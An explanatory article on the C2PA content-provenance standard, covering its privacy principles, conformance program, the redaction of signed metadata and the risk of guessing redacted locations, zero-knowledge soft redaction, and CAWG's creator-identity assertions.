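# C2PA's guiding principles and privacy by design in content provenance standards

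## The guiding principles of 2021 and whom they bind

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a standards body within the Linux Foundation. It publishes an open specification for recording a digital file's provenance, meaning how the file was created and what people and programs did to it afterwards. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the specification attaches a signed record, publicly called a Content Credential, which other software can read. The specification has reached version 2.4 and, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), covers the usual formats for images, video, audio and documents. It also provides standard statements for declaring that AI generated or altered a file.

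A file's provenance record can easily reveal information about a person. Location data that helps a newspaper confirm where a picture comes from can also help the police find the photographer. C2PA's members agreed on a set of guiding principles before writing the first specification, and most of the later argument about privacy goes back to three promises in them: nobody has to give a name, users consent to what a tool records about them, and people can remove sensitive details afterwards.

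### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a photojournalist covers a demonstration with a camera that supports the standard. Her image file is the *asset*. When she presses the shutter, software in the camera (the *claim generator*) writes several labelled statements about the asset, called *assertions*. In an example from C2PA's September 2024 specification, one assertion holds the camera's details and GPS location, another a thumbnail, and another a cryptographic hash of the image. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the number, so the hash ties the record to this exact picture.

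The camera then writes the *claim*, a list that refers to the assertions by their hashes, and signs it with a private key. It includes a *signing certificate* with the signature, in X.509, the same format used to identify websites. An organisation called a certificate authority uses the certificate to vouch for who or what holds the key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the *manifest*, which the camera embeds in the JPEG.

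Back at the newspaper, an editor crops the picture in a program that also supports C2PA. The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which records the crop and refers to the first. The newspaper then posts the picture to a social network that strips out all metadata, including the manifests. A program can still use a *soft binding*, either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint calculated from them, to look up a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

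A reader can open the picture in a validator, a program that recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones. If everything passes, the reader knows that the record is intact, that it belongs to this picture, and that it came from the signer named in the certificate. The checks don't show whether the scene is true, because the camera would also have signed a picture of a staged demonstration. C2PA warns in its own assessment of possible harms that a file with a valid manifest can still be misinformation, and that a file without one may be genuine. Under the guiding principles, specifications should likewise let people verify where a record came from and judge the content for themselves.

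### Where the principles came from

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 to promote provenance metadata. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, Adobe joined Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic in February 2021 to set up C2PA, which would write the specification for this metadata.

Most of these founders were technology companies. The human rights case came largely from WITNESS, an organisation with three decades' experience of helping people use video to document abuses. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), written by WITNESS staff, recounts the organisation's role. WITNESS had published a report in 2019, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, on the dilemmas of building systems that authenticate media, and had run workshops in Malaysia,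 Brazil and South Africa. This work led WITNESS to argue for provenance that preserves privacy. It then contributed human rights perspectives and use cases to the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 white paper, which laid the groundwork for C2PA, and joined the coalition at its start.

WITNESS helped draft the guiding principles as one of its first efforts in the C2PA. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory write that when a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could point to a commitment the other members had already endorsed, rather than argue again for the value of privacy. They also concede that such protections risk becoming symbolic if nobody enforces them.

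The published principles are undated, but C2PA states in its specification that it created them before developing the specification. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2021, so the principles date from the coalition's first ten months.

### The privacy clauses

The principles use capitalised keywords, as internet standards do. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that allows exceptions for good reason, and MAY a free choice. C2PA opens the privacy section by requiring specifications to respect the common privacy concerns of every group of intended users. Those groups include human rights defenders and citizen journalists in dangerous places, as well as social media platforms and legal systems. A court may want to know who was using a camera, even when that person needs to stay anonymous. Nine more detailed clauses follow, six of which are most relevant here.

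The clause on identity forbids specifications from requiring the name of the person or organisation behind an assertion or claim, though they may offer an optional way to include it. Our photojournalist's picture can therefore carry a complete manifest that doesn't mention her. The manifest still needs a signature, and in C2PA's trust model a reader's confidence depends on the signer's identity. Since version 2.0 of the specification, which removed people from the core standard, the signer has been a piece of hardware or software.

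The principles say that tools MUST disclose the nature of the information they will capture, record or store on a user's behalf, and MUST obtain informed consent first. Tools SHOULD also present the tradeoffs concisely and accurately. People often summarise this as "opt-in", but the principles do not use that term. It comes from the introduction to the specification, which describes C2PA's aim as "global, opt-in, adoption". The term is ambiguous there because it could refer to a manufacturer choosing to build the feature or a photographer choosing to use it, and the photographer has that choice only if the manufacturer provides it.

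A related clause requires tools to let users control which identity, if any, goes into the record. The photojournalist might attach her byline to a picture of a press conference but leave it off her pictures of the demonstration.

Specifications must also allow creators, editors and publishers to remove sensitive information before they share a file, and later participants must learn that something was removed. C2PA does not define "sensitive". Specifications must also allow certain information to be marked as not removable, and compliant tools must refuse to validate an asset from which someone has removed it anyway. Finally, no specification may rely on filtering at display time to achieve privacy. Information that needs to be removed should be permanently deleted from the file, because if a program only hides the GPS position on screen, anyone can still find it by opening the file in a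 different program.

These clauses can conflict. The right to remove information stops wherever someone has marked it as permanent, and the principles leave open who may apply the mark and to what. This can hurt some artists who would rather not reveal their techniques. C2PA (2024), in a table of mitigations for possible harms, acknowledges that once a manifest contains a creator's editing actions, redacting them means either an invalid manifest or a new claim. These artists are therefore better off deciding what to disclose before the tool records their edits.

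The duty to announce a removal also has a drawback. From a notice that someone deleted the location, the next reader learns that there was a location and that somebody wanted it gone. Without the notice, however, a redacted record would look the same as a complete one, and a dishonest editor could remove an inconvenient fact without being noticed. It is hard to see how any scheme could avoid this tradeoff entirely.

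Permanent deletion is hard to reconcile with another of the nine clauses, which requires specifications to allow storage in the file or in the cloud. If a repository still holds the older manifest, a soft binding may lead back to the deleted information. C2PA lists this among the harms that may still occur.

### Who has to obey

Seven of the nine detailed clauses set requirements for C2PA's own specifications. The other two, on consent and on control over identity, set requirements for tools. C2PA can meet the seven by writing its specifications accordingly, and anyone can read the text to check whether it did. Meeting the other two also depends on the companies that make the tools, such as camera manufacturers, which design their own menus.

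| Clause | Who must act | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a person is optional | C2PA, in the specification | The specification itself |
| Disclosure and informed consent | Tool makers | Non-binding guidance |
| User control over identity | Tool makers | Non-binding guidance |
| Sensitive information is removable, with notice | C2PA, in the specification | The specification itself |
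| Some information is not removable | C2PA, and makers of tools that validate | The specification and conformance checks |
| No reliance on hiding data at display | C2PA, in the specification | The specification itself |

C2PA revised one sentence in its specification to reflect this limit. In January 2024, the introduction to version 2.0 of *Content Credentials* stated as fact that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included", and over which pieces. By September of that year, the sentence instead "strongly encouraged" implementers to give creators and publishers control over whether *certain* provenance data was included, and C2PA kept that wording in version 2.3 in December 2025. The later wording is weaker but more accurate, because a specification for file formats and signatures never gave a photographer control over her camera's settings, and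 the revision reflects the fact that the manufacturer decides.

The consent rule reappears in C2PA's user-experience guidance, a separate document for designers of screens and menus. C2PA writes there that implementers "must always allow" users to opt into features that record personally identifiable information, and recommends telling users clearly in advance and previewing what others will see. But C2PA describes the guidance as "recommendations, not mandates". The opt-in rule is also narrower than the original principle, which covers any information that a tool records on the user's behalf, not only information that identifies a person. A designer could reasonably conclude that an editing history without a name in it needs no opt-in.

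The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reached a similar view in its report on C2PA. The group credited the specification with allowing some redaction and the coalition with calling for opt-in use, but warned that products could override the privacy guidance.

### The harm assessment

Outside the privacy section, the principles also require C2PA to review its specifications for possible abuse, threats to human rights and disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups. WITNESS pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force to do this work. It co-chairs the task force and led the harm assessment.

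The task force adapted two existing methods, Microsoft's framework for modelling harms and a human rights due diligence procedure from the consultancy BSR. Members first identify the technology's purposes and everyone it may affect, including people who never use it. They then list how intended use, misuse or abuse could hurt those people, and rate each harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Finally, they propose countermeasures. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory report that WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok, and that the assessment now covers 38 potential harms in four categories: denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical harm or emotional distress.

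The ratings reflect where C2PA's expert reviewers and the people they consulted expected trouble, not counts of incidents. In the June 2024 ratings, C2PA (2024) gives the loss of anonymity and pseudonymity a high severity and a high likelihood. Its example is a human rights activist who accidentally includes a location in a manifest and becomes a target. The use of manifest repositories to enforce restrictive speech laws rates high for severity but only low to moderate for likelihood. "Implied falsehood" rates high on all five scales, although it doesn't involve leaked data. People may come to suspect that any picture without credentials is false, even if its creator had good reason to leave them off.

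The assessment refers to governments throughout. C2PA warns that its privacy features do not stop governments from using the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches". One entry describes a law that uses the standard to force journalists to identify themselves.

The countermeasures are less impressive than the list of harms. For most of the privacy harms, C2PA's table lists much the same countermeasures, that the specification requires no sensitive information and that the guidance recommends consent. But the table also includes calls for lobbying against harmful laws and for "parallel compliance mechanisms to ensure implementations comply with C2PA's Guiding Principles". So by June 2024 the coalition's own task force did not regard recommendations as enough and wanted a way to hold products to the principles.

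### What the conformance program checks

C2PA opened a conformance program on 4 June 2025. Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design it, had explained the need for it a few weeks earlier in a talk that Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises. Perry said that the coalition had published a specification, but "you can't control the use of the specification".

The program gives C2PA some control through its trust list, which names the certificate authorities whose certificates validators should trust. C2PA (2025) explains that the list was internal and unofficial until the program took it over. Companies outside the program may still build C2PA products and declare for themselves that these meet the specification. But when a validator finds an intact manifest from a signer outside the list, it reports the manifest as "valid" rather than "trusted", the better result. C2PA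 froze the older interim list on 1 January 2026, so new products have to pass through the program to get the "trusted" result. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had done so, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

C2PA holds products and certificate authorities to three documents: the specification, a certificate policy and a set of security requirements. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement, submits diagrams and other evidence, and describes how the product generates and stores its keys and resists misconfiguration and abuse. When the program launched, C2PA relied on applicants' own assertions that they met the requirements and planned to add independent checks later. Successful products receive one of two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's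 *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level.

Neither description of the program mentions a test of consent screens, default settings or any other privacy practice. Perry's talk during the planning listed privacy, inclusion and equity requirements among the program's "control documents", so the detailed rules may contain a privacy provision that the summaries omit, but C2PA does not advertise one as something that products must pass. An assurance level indicates confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. A camera designed to record the photographer's location without asking could therefore reach the higher level under the published criteria.

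The program does help enforce the promises that C2PA wrote into the specification. For instance, a validator that accepted an improper removal would be producing incorrect results and should fail. The program does not help enforce the consent clause, which was never added to its tests. The task force had asked for a compliance mechanism that would hold products to the principles, but the one that arrived in 2025 holds them to the specification.

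C2PA adds to the difficulty in its deployment guidance of July 2026, which suggests that organisations ask vendors whether credentials go on automatically, "without relying on individuals to enable a setting". This is sensible for a government agency that wants to label all its AI-generated images. An automatic setting can coexist with consent if staff know about it and have agreed to it, but the guidance does not mention that condition. It also advises treating files with missing credentials cautiously, which is close to the "implied falsehood" that the harm assessment rated high on every scale. Consent means less when refusing has consequences. A 2026 WITNESS report on surveillance, described by Masnick (2026), includes a documentary maker whose distributors require her to use C2PA software. Laws that make labelling compulsory make refusing harder still.

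### A proposal for outside oversight

While the program was still being prepared, WITNESS began to argue for an independent body to deal with products that pass every technical test but break the law, violate human rights or defeat the purpose of the standard. The body could recommend sanctions, up to revoking a product's certificates. Validators would then stop treating the product's new signatures as trusted.

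Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory set four conditions for such a body. Its findings must be able to trigger action within the conformance program. It must be independent of product makers, certificate authorities and C2PA itself, its members must come from a range of regions and backgrounds, and it must work under a public charter with a right of appeal. They insist on independence because, in their view, an industry-led coalition policing its own members would tend to reproduce the incentives that push human rights aside.

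Not every standards body accepts that enforcement is its job. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has a maxim that its members are not "the Protocol Police". Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory acknowledge that formal oversight can be unnecessary or even counterproductive in some settings. Revocation is also poorly suited to privacy complaints, because withdrawing a camera's trusted status over a bad consent screen would penalise the same photographers whose privacy the screen had not protected.

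In June 2025 the proposal was "still under conceptual development". C2PA's deployment guidance of July 2026 describes the conformance program and its public lists at some length but mentions no independent body.

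## Redaction: removing information from a signed record, 2021 to 2026

Under C2PA's guiding principles, people must be able to remove sensitive information before they share a file. This is hard to combine with digital signatures, which normally cover every byte of a document. If a newspaper deletes the GPS position from a signed record, the signature check fails, and readers cannot tell the deletion from tampering. The newspaper could sign the shortened record again, but readers would then have to trust the newspaper about everything the camera had recorded.

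C2PA avoids the problem because the camera signs only its claim, with the hashes of the assertions, and not the assertions themselves.

### How the signature survives

Besides the hash, each entry in the claim gives the assertion's address within the file. The address ends in a label, such as `c2pa.metadata`, which identifies the type of assertion. If someone later deletes an assertion, its entry stays in the claim, so the signed bytes don't change and the signature remains valid.

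At this point a validator would still reject the file, because it looks for every assertion on the list and one is missing. A later manifest has to account for the gap. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA describes the procedure, which it calls redaction:

1. A program opens the file and starts a new manifest that builds on the existing one.
2. It deletes the assertion, or keeps the labelled container and replaces the contents with zeros.
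3. It adds the assertion's address to a field of the new claim named `redacted_assertions`.
4. It signs the new claim.

C2PA strongly recommends, but does not require, that the program also record the redaction in the new manifest's edit history. If the picture hasn't changed, the program must use an *update manifest*, which adds statements about the file but contains no new hash of the picture.

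The rules let any later program redact assertions, even after several edits, without permission from the photographer or the original signer. But a claim cannot redact assertions in its own manifest, so a photojournalist who wants to remove the location from her camera's manifest has to add a second manifest or ask her publisher to do it.

A validator starts with the newest manifest and works back through the earlier ones, collecting every address that a claim lists as redacted. Redaction changes a manifest's contents, so the validator checks a redacted manifest against a hash of its signature instead of a hash of the whole manifest. The next manifest in the chain stores both hashes. The validator then verifies the signature and checks the remaining assertions.

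| What the validator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A missing assertion that no later claim lists as redacted | Rejects the claim |
| An assertion listed as redacted whose contents are still in the file | Rejects the claim |
| A claim that lists one of its own assertions as redacted | Rejects the claim |
| A redacted edit history, or a redacted hash of the picture | Rejects the claim |
| Any other redacted assertion | Accepts the gap and checks the rest |

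Redaction can fail on files that have passed through older software. Older formats for linking one manifest to the next stored only a hash of the whole previous manifest. If someone redacts that previous manifest, the hash no longer matches and the link fails validation.

### What has to stay

The principles called for some information to be impossible to remove but didn't say who would choose it. C2PA makes that choice in the specification, by type of assertion. Version 2.0, published in January 2024, protects only the edit history from redaction, which C2PA considers essential to understanding what happened to a file. By version 2.2, in May 2025, C2PA had also protected the hashes that tie a manifest to its picture. Without that rule, someone could use an update manifest, which has no such hash of its own, to remove the camera's hash and then attach the record to a different picture.

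The ban on redacting the edit history can leave private information in the record. An entry can include the time of the edit, the software used and a free-text description. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends a description for edits that don't fit a standard category. An editor who types a source's name into a description cannot redact the name afterwards.

The editor could still discard the whole record. C2PA generally advises against this but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. The resulting file contains no notice that anything is missing, even though an editor who removes a single assertion has to disclose the removal.

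### Deleting the location and keeping the camera

Suppose the photojournalist's camera has put the latitude, longitude, camera maker and model into a single metadata assertion. Her publisher wants to delete the location but still tell readers which camera took the picture. Redaction works only on whole assertions, and nobody may modify an assertion once a claim lists it. The publisher therefore redacts the entire assertion, then adds a new one containing only the maker and model to its own manifest.

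A sample program in Adobe's *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026), a library for building C2PA software, does the first half of this. It puts coordinates and camera details into one assertion, redacts the assertion through an update manifest, gives personal information as the reason, and confirms that the file still validates as "trusted".

After the redaction, the camera details have weaker backing because the camera's own signature no longer covers them. Instead, the publisher either vouches for them under its own signature or lists them as "gathered", which means it includes them without taking responsibility for them.

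A reader can still learn a lot from the redacted file. The label shows that someone removed metadata, but not which fields. Since the publisher has put the camera details back, a reader may well guess that the missing part was the location. Redaction can remove only assertions, so the camera's claim also remains, along with the signing certificate and any trusted time-stamp. The claim includes the name of the hardware or software that wrote it and sometimes a title for the picture.

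The location may also remain elsewhere in the file. Cameras have long written GPS positions into Exif, the ordinary metadata of a JPEG, and C2PA recommends copying such values into the manifest. Redacting the assertion doesn't remove the Exif copy, which any photo viewer can display. C2PA also recommends that the hash tying the manifest to the file cover this ordinary metadata. If it does, the file no longer matches the hash once the Exif location is deleted, and the publisher needs a full manifest with a new hash instead of an update manifest.

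Thumbnails cause a similar problem. If the publisher crops a bystander out of the picture, the camera's thumbnail may still show the bystander until someone redacts the thumbnail too.

### Guessing what was deleted

The hash of the deleted assertion has to stay in the camera's claim, because removing it would invalidate the signature. An attacker can't practically reverse a hash function such as SHA-256 to recover the location, but can compute the hashes of possible locations and look for a match.

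Suppose an attacker knows that the photograph comes from a city near the equator, within a square 50 km on each side, and that the camera records positions to the nearest 11 m or so. That leaves roughly 21 million possible positions, which a laptop can hash in under a minute. Finer coordinates lengthen the search but don't prevent it. Adobe's sample gives longitude to a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc, about 19 cm at the equator. At that precision, the square would contain some 73 billion positions, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second.

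The attacker also needs the rest of the assertion, exactly as the camera wrote it, because the hash covers all of it. An unknown lens setting or time of capture multiplies the number of guesses needed. In the example, however, the publisher has republished the assertion's only other fields.

C2PA introduced a defence in version 1.1, in September 2022. A program can add a *salt*, 16 or 32 random bytes, to an assertion before hashing it. Even the shorter salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the attacker would have to guess it together with the location, so the search is infeasible as long as the salt is secret. But salting is optional, and the camera has to do it at capture, since a publisher can't change a hash the camera has already signed.

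A tool can also follow the redaction rules exactly and still leave the salt in the file, where an attacker could use it to run the same 21 million guesses. The salt sits in the assertion's description box, next to the label, while the data sits in separate content boxes. If a program keeps the labelled container, as the rules allow, it has to blank only the content boxes. Version 2.3 does not require it to erase the salt, and the validator checks only that the content and any padding are zeros. Deleting the whole assertion, which the rules also allow, is safer because it removes the salt too.

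### Copies from before the redaction

An attacker may not need to guess if a repository stored the manifest before the redaction. Redacting an assertion doesn't alter the pixels, so a soft binding can still lead to the unredacted copy.

C2PA acknowledges this risk in its implementation guidance and recommends telling creators about it. In one scenario from the guidance, Alice, a photojournalist, licenses a picture to a news publisher, which adds a soft binding and stores a copy of the manifests in a repository run by a consortium of news organisations. Alice has little control over that copy because the publisher chose to store it and the consortium holds it.

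The notice of redaction may help someone find the original manifest, because it contains an address that includes the unique identifier of the camera's manifest. C2PA's standard interface for repositories lets a program download a manifest by its identifier, so if a repository holds the original under that identifier, a program can request it without reading the watermark. The interface supports access controls, but each repository decides whether to use them.

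C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove material, or choose which manifests the public can search. A newspaper could then keep a detailed record for its own archive and release a redacted one. But the guidance is not binding, and C2PA notes that several independent repositories are emerging, with no central one. A photographer who wanted a record deleted would have to find every copy and get each operator to agree.

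The guidance also describes replacing a standard assertion with an encrypted version under a private label, which can hide what kind of information it contains. If the camera did this at capture, copies of the assertion in repositories would be unreadable without the key. But the data would still exist, and anyone who obtained the key could read it.

### Proving something about a hidden location

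With ordinary redaction, the newspaper must publish either the exact location or no location at all. A reader may only want to know that a photograph comes from Nairobi, not which street it shows. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) propose an option in between, using proofs that show a secret value meets a condition without revealing the value. For example, a person could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

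In this method, the newspaper's program reads the location from the camera's manifest, generates a proof that the location is within a chosen distance of a public point, redacts the original assertion in the usual way, and attaches the proof in an update manifest.

The proof relies on the standard formula for distances on a sphere. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, whose latitudes differ by Δφ and longitudes by Δλ, a program calculates

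a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2).

The distance between the points is 2R arcsin √a, where R is the Earth's radius. Because the distance grows with *a*, the program can show that the distance is at most D by showing that *a* is at most sin²(D/2R), without computing the square root or the arcsine. Sines and cosines take a lot of computation inside a proof, so Awan and Collomosse replace them with polynomials. They tested several versions on 20,000 random pairs of points. The table gives the 99th-percentile errors.

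| Scale | Flat-map formula | Degree-5 polynomials | Degree-7 polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City (50 km) | 0.2 m | 36 m | 0.1 m |
| Region (300 km) | 51 m | 214 m | 0.8 m |
| Country (1,500 km) | 7.8 km | 1.1 km | 6.8 m |
| Continent (8,000 km) | 3,173 km | 7.6 km | 62 m |

They chose degree 5 as the best compromise between accuracy and computation. On a MacBook, a proof took 0.64 seconds to generate and 222 milliseconds to verify, and occupied 768 bytes. For a single city, the simpler flat-map formula would be more accurate and require less computation.

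The proof is weakest in its connection to the camera, because Awan and Collomosse's formal definition leaves out the hash that the camera signed. They write that this hash binds the proof to the original assertion, but the definition covers only whether the prover knows a value that satisfies the condition and matches a *commitment*, a kind of sealed copy that the redacting party makes for itself. To connect the proof to the camera, it would also have to show that the original assertion, with the hidden location restored, produces the signed hash.

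The size of the proof system points to the same problem. A program has to express everything it proves as arithmetic constraints, and the location proof has 334. C2PA allows only SHA-2 hashes and recommends SHA-256, which processes data in 64-byte blocks, with 64 rounds per block. Each round includes two bitwise operations on 32-bit words, and a straightforward implementation needs at least one multiplication per bit for each operation. That makes at least 4,096 multiplications per block, before counting additions, and a metadata assertion usually fills several blocks. Awan and Collomosse itemise all 279 constraints in a related proof about faces, and none computes a hash or a commitment.

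As described, the proof shows only that the newspaper knows some point within, say, 50 km of central Nairobi, which anyone with a map could prove. A dishonest newspaper could delete a location in Mombasa and attach a valid proof about Nairobi. Readers still have to trust the newspaper's signature on the update manifest, and a plain signed statement that the picture was taken near Nairobi would give them the same assurance.

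This looks fixable in two ways. The proof could include the SHA-256 calculation, but it would take much longer to generate. The largest circuit that Awan and Collomosse timed, with 4,119 constraints, already took 87 seconds. Or the camera could sign a commitment designed to make proofs faster to generate. C2PA's restriction to SHA-2 doesn't apply inside custom assertions, but camera makers would have to add the feature.

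Soft redaction can also make a hidden location easier to guess. The hash of the original assertion remains in the claim, and the proof publishes a circle that contains the location. If the camera added no salt, an attacker can test guesses against the hash, starting inside the circle. Awan and Collomosse warn of a related attack on services that answer repeated questions, in which someone gradually narrows down a hidden location by asking whether it lies near different points.

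They also apply the method to the fingerprints that repositories use to check whether a recovered manifest belongs to a picture. The service proves that a new picture's fingerprint is close to a stored one without publishing the stored one. Whether this catches forgeries depends heavily on the kind of fingerprint. In 2,000 simulated attacks that moved a watermark to the wrong picture, the best kind rejected all 2,000 and the worst only 418. The method hides the stored fingerprint from the public but doesn't delete it, because the service needs it to answer each new query.

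The standard has no assertion type for zero-knowledge proofs, so the prototype stores its location proof in a custom assertion. An ordinary C2PA validator checks that nobody has altered the custom assertion since signing, but it doesn't verify the proof itself. A file with an invalid proof could therefore validate as "trusted".

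## Version 2.0 moves creator identity to another group, 2024 and after

Redaction doesn't remove a manifest's signing certificate, so if the certificate names the photographer, her name stays in the file as long as the manifest does. Until January 2024, C2PA allowed people to sign manifests and gave tools several other standard places to record a creator's name. Version 2.0 removed these options from the core specification, and a separate group has since built a replacement.

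### Names in versions 1.0 to 1.4

In the early versions, an "actor" could be a camera, an editing program, the person using it or an organisation, and any actor could hold the key that signed a claim. C2PA explained in version 1.3 (April 2023) that the signer didn't have to be human and could use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. Naming anyone was therefore already optional, as the guiding principles required. Version 2.0 removed the built-in ways of naming someone.

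One of these was the Verifiable Credential, a format from the web standards body W3C for signed statements about a person or organisation. In C2PA's example, the National Press Photographers Association issues a credential stating that John Doe is a member. Our photojournalist could have given a similar credential to her editing program. The program would have stored it in the manifest and referred to it in an assertion about authorship or copyright.

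Such a credential shows that the association vouches for John Doe's membership, but it contains nothing about the photograph. C2PA warned that credentials were "not a mechanism for verifying that a particular actor authorised a claim", and the standard did not cover how to check them. Eric Scouten, an engineering manager at Adobe, pointed out in his presentation *Binding Identity to Publicly-Visible Content* (2023) that the credentials were open to replay attacks, in which someone copies a credential from a genuine picture into a fake one. He also asked how a creator could disprove a false statement that she had taken part.

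Removing a name was also awkward, because a publisher had to blank the credential and redact the assertion that referred to it, or the file would fail validation. If that assertion also contained the copyright notice, the redaction removed the notice too.

Creators did not usually sign the claims. According to Scouten, companies such as Adobe and the device manufacturers held the signing certificates, which was feasible for larger businesses but less so for individuals.

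### What C2PA changed in January 2024

In the version history, C2PA calls version 2.0 "a significant departure from previous versions". In this version, actors "can only be hardware or software entities", and C2PA lists the other identity changes as consequences of this "philosophical change".

| Change in version 2.0 | Effect on privacy | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Only hardware or software counts as an actor, and the claim generator must be the signer | The certificate, which nobody can redact, should name a tool instead of a person | The signature identifies the product that wrote the record |
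| Only X.509 certificates may sign | Little by itself, because these certificates can also name people | Validators have one kind of signing credential to support |
| No Verifiable Credentials, no actors field in the edit history, no identified humans in assertion metadata | Tools lose the standard places for recording names | C2PA drops credentials that anyone could copy |
| No training and data mining assertion, no endorsement assertion | Almost none | Creators need another specification to state whether AI developers may train on their work |
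| Separate lists of "created" and "gathered" assertions | Almost none, because both lists are equally visible | Readers can see what the signer vouches for |

Suppose the photojournalist crops her picture and types a caption. The editing program can list its record of the crop as created and the caption as gathered. The program's signature covers both lists, so nobody can change either list unnoticed. But the program's maker vouches only for the crop, because it cannot know whether the caption is true or whether the name typed under it belongs to the person who typed it.

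C2PA applied the new philosophy unevenly. The glossary in version 2.0 still defines an actor as "human or non-human" and gives the person using a tool as an example. But in the introduction to version 1.3, C2PA promised information about "who created or changed an asset", while the equivalent passage in version 2.0 covers only what changed and how. C2PA also dropped the word identity from the design goal on privacy, which had listed it among the information that actors should control.

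A tool can still record a name, because any company may define its own type of assertion. The rule that the tool should sign, rather than the person or organisation producing the content, is also looser than the version history suggests. In *C2PA and Identity*, a talk to the Trust over IP Foundation, Scouten (2024) described it as "strong guidance (but not requirement)".

### Why C2PA made the change

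The version history does not explain the new philosophy. Scouten's talk, a month after the release, gives the fullest account from someone close to the work. Version 1.4 ran to 217 pages, and C2PA wanted a shorter specification, so it kept the information that a machine can attest and left human statements to custom assertions. Scouten added that C2PA had deprecated the old authorship assertion because it did not bind an identity securely to the content.

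Neither reason concerns privacy. The timing also suggests that version 2.0 was not a decision in favour of anonymity, though its effects may make it look like one. In September 2023, four months before the release, Scouten had proposed a stronger replacement for the creator credentials that version 2.0 removed, and developing it became his full-time job at Adobe that November.

Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, wrote to a W3C mailing list that dropping the opt-out from AI training "could let people think that C2PA is not interested". Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe answered that a new group would manage the opt-out assertion with no technical changes. Rosenthol (2024) also wrote that C2PA wanted to encourage other groups to build extensions, which fits Scouten's account of a narrower core.

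### The Creator Assertions Working Group

The new group was the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which Scouten introduced publicly in February 2024 and has led since. It took over identity, along with the training and endorsement assertions. Its early meetings included people from outside Adobe, and minutes from CAWG (2024) list newcomers from Microsoft, Trust over IP and Starling Labs, among others.

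CAWG approved version 1.0 of its identity assertion on 9 September 2024. It had removed W3C credentials from the draft that February, intending to restore them later, so version 1.0 defined only one signing method, which used X.509 certificates. That method suited organisations better than individuals, and version 1.1 added one for people without certificates. In March 2025, CAWG became a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops digital identity standards, in collaboration with Trust over IP. DIF (2026) announced the approval of the newest version, 1.3, in August.

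C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, which accompanies version 2.4 of the core specification, recommends CAWG's specifications to anyone who wants to identify a person or organisation in a manifest. Under this guidance, organisations should follow CAWG's Organizational Identity Profile, while a tool making statements as itself should use the ordinary claim signature, with a certificate issued under the conformance program. A manifest can contain a creator's name, as it could before 2024, but CAWG now writes the rules for it.

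### How an organisation signs

Suppose the newspaper wants its name on the demonstration picture. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), it would proceed as follows:

1. The newspaper obtains an X.509 certificate in its own name.
2. Its editing software creates the other assertions, including the *hard binding*, which contains the hash of the picture.
3. The software draws up a list of the assertions the newspaper wants to stand behind, with the hash of each. The list must include the hard binding. The newspaper can also state its role, such as publisher or editor.
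4. The newspaper signs the list with its own key.
5. The software puts the list and signature into an identity assertion, adds that assertion to the claim, and signs the claim with the software's certificate.

The manifest now has two signatures. The software maker vouches for its record of the edits, and the newspaper vouches for the assertions on its list. The photographer can add her own identity assertion, which the newspaper can endorse by adding it to its list.

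A validator that supports CAWG's specification first checks the manifest, then the newspaper's signature, and then whether it trusts the authority that issued the newspaper's certificate. If it has no basis for trusting the authority, it reports the identity as "well-formed" instead of "trusted".

### How an individual signs through an aggregator

An individual can use an *identity claims aggregator*, a service that checks her accounts or documents and signs on her behalf. The October 2024 draft of CAWG's *Identity Assertion* 1.1 describes the process in two stages.

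In the first stage, before she signs any pictures, the photojournalist connects to the aggregator from her digital wallet, an app that holds credentials such as a press card. The wallet shows her what information the aggregator has requested and sends it if she agrees. The aggregator then verifies the information and keeps it for later. She can also prove that she controls a social media account by logging in to it.

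The second stage happens for each picture in which she asks to include her identity. Her software sends the aggregator the list of assertions and a token that identifies her. The aggregator combines the list with one or more of her verified identities in a new credential for that picture alone, signs it, and sends it back. The software places the credential in the identity assertion and signs the claim as usual.

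CAWG defines four kinds of verified identity: a check of government documents, membership of an organisation, control of a social media account, and control of a cryptocurrency wallet. A document check must include the person's name exactly as it appears on the documents. A social media check requires a username but not a legal name, so a creator can build a reputation under a pseudonym. But CAWG's example credential lists a social media account called "Silly Cats 929" alongside a name from identity documents, an employer and a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who copied the example literally would reveal who was behind the pseudonym.

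The aggregator also collects sensitive records. It receives only hashes, not the picture itself, but if it keeps them, it can match them to the picture's manifest after publication. A government that obtained those records could learn which pictures a pseudonymous photographer had signed, even if the public credential gave only her username.

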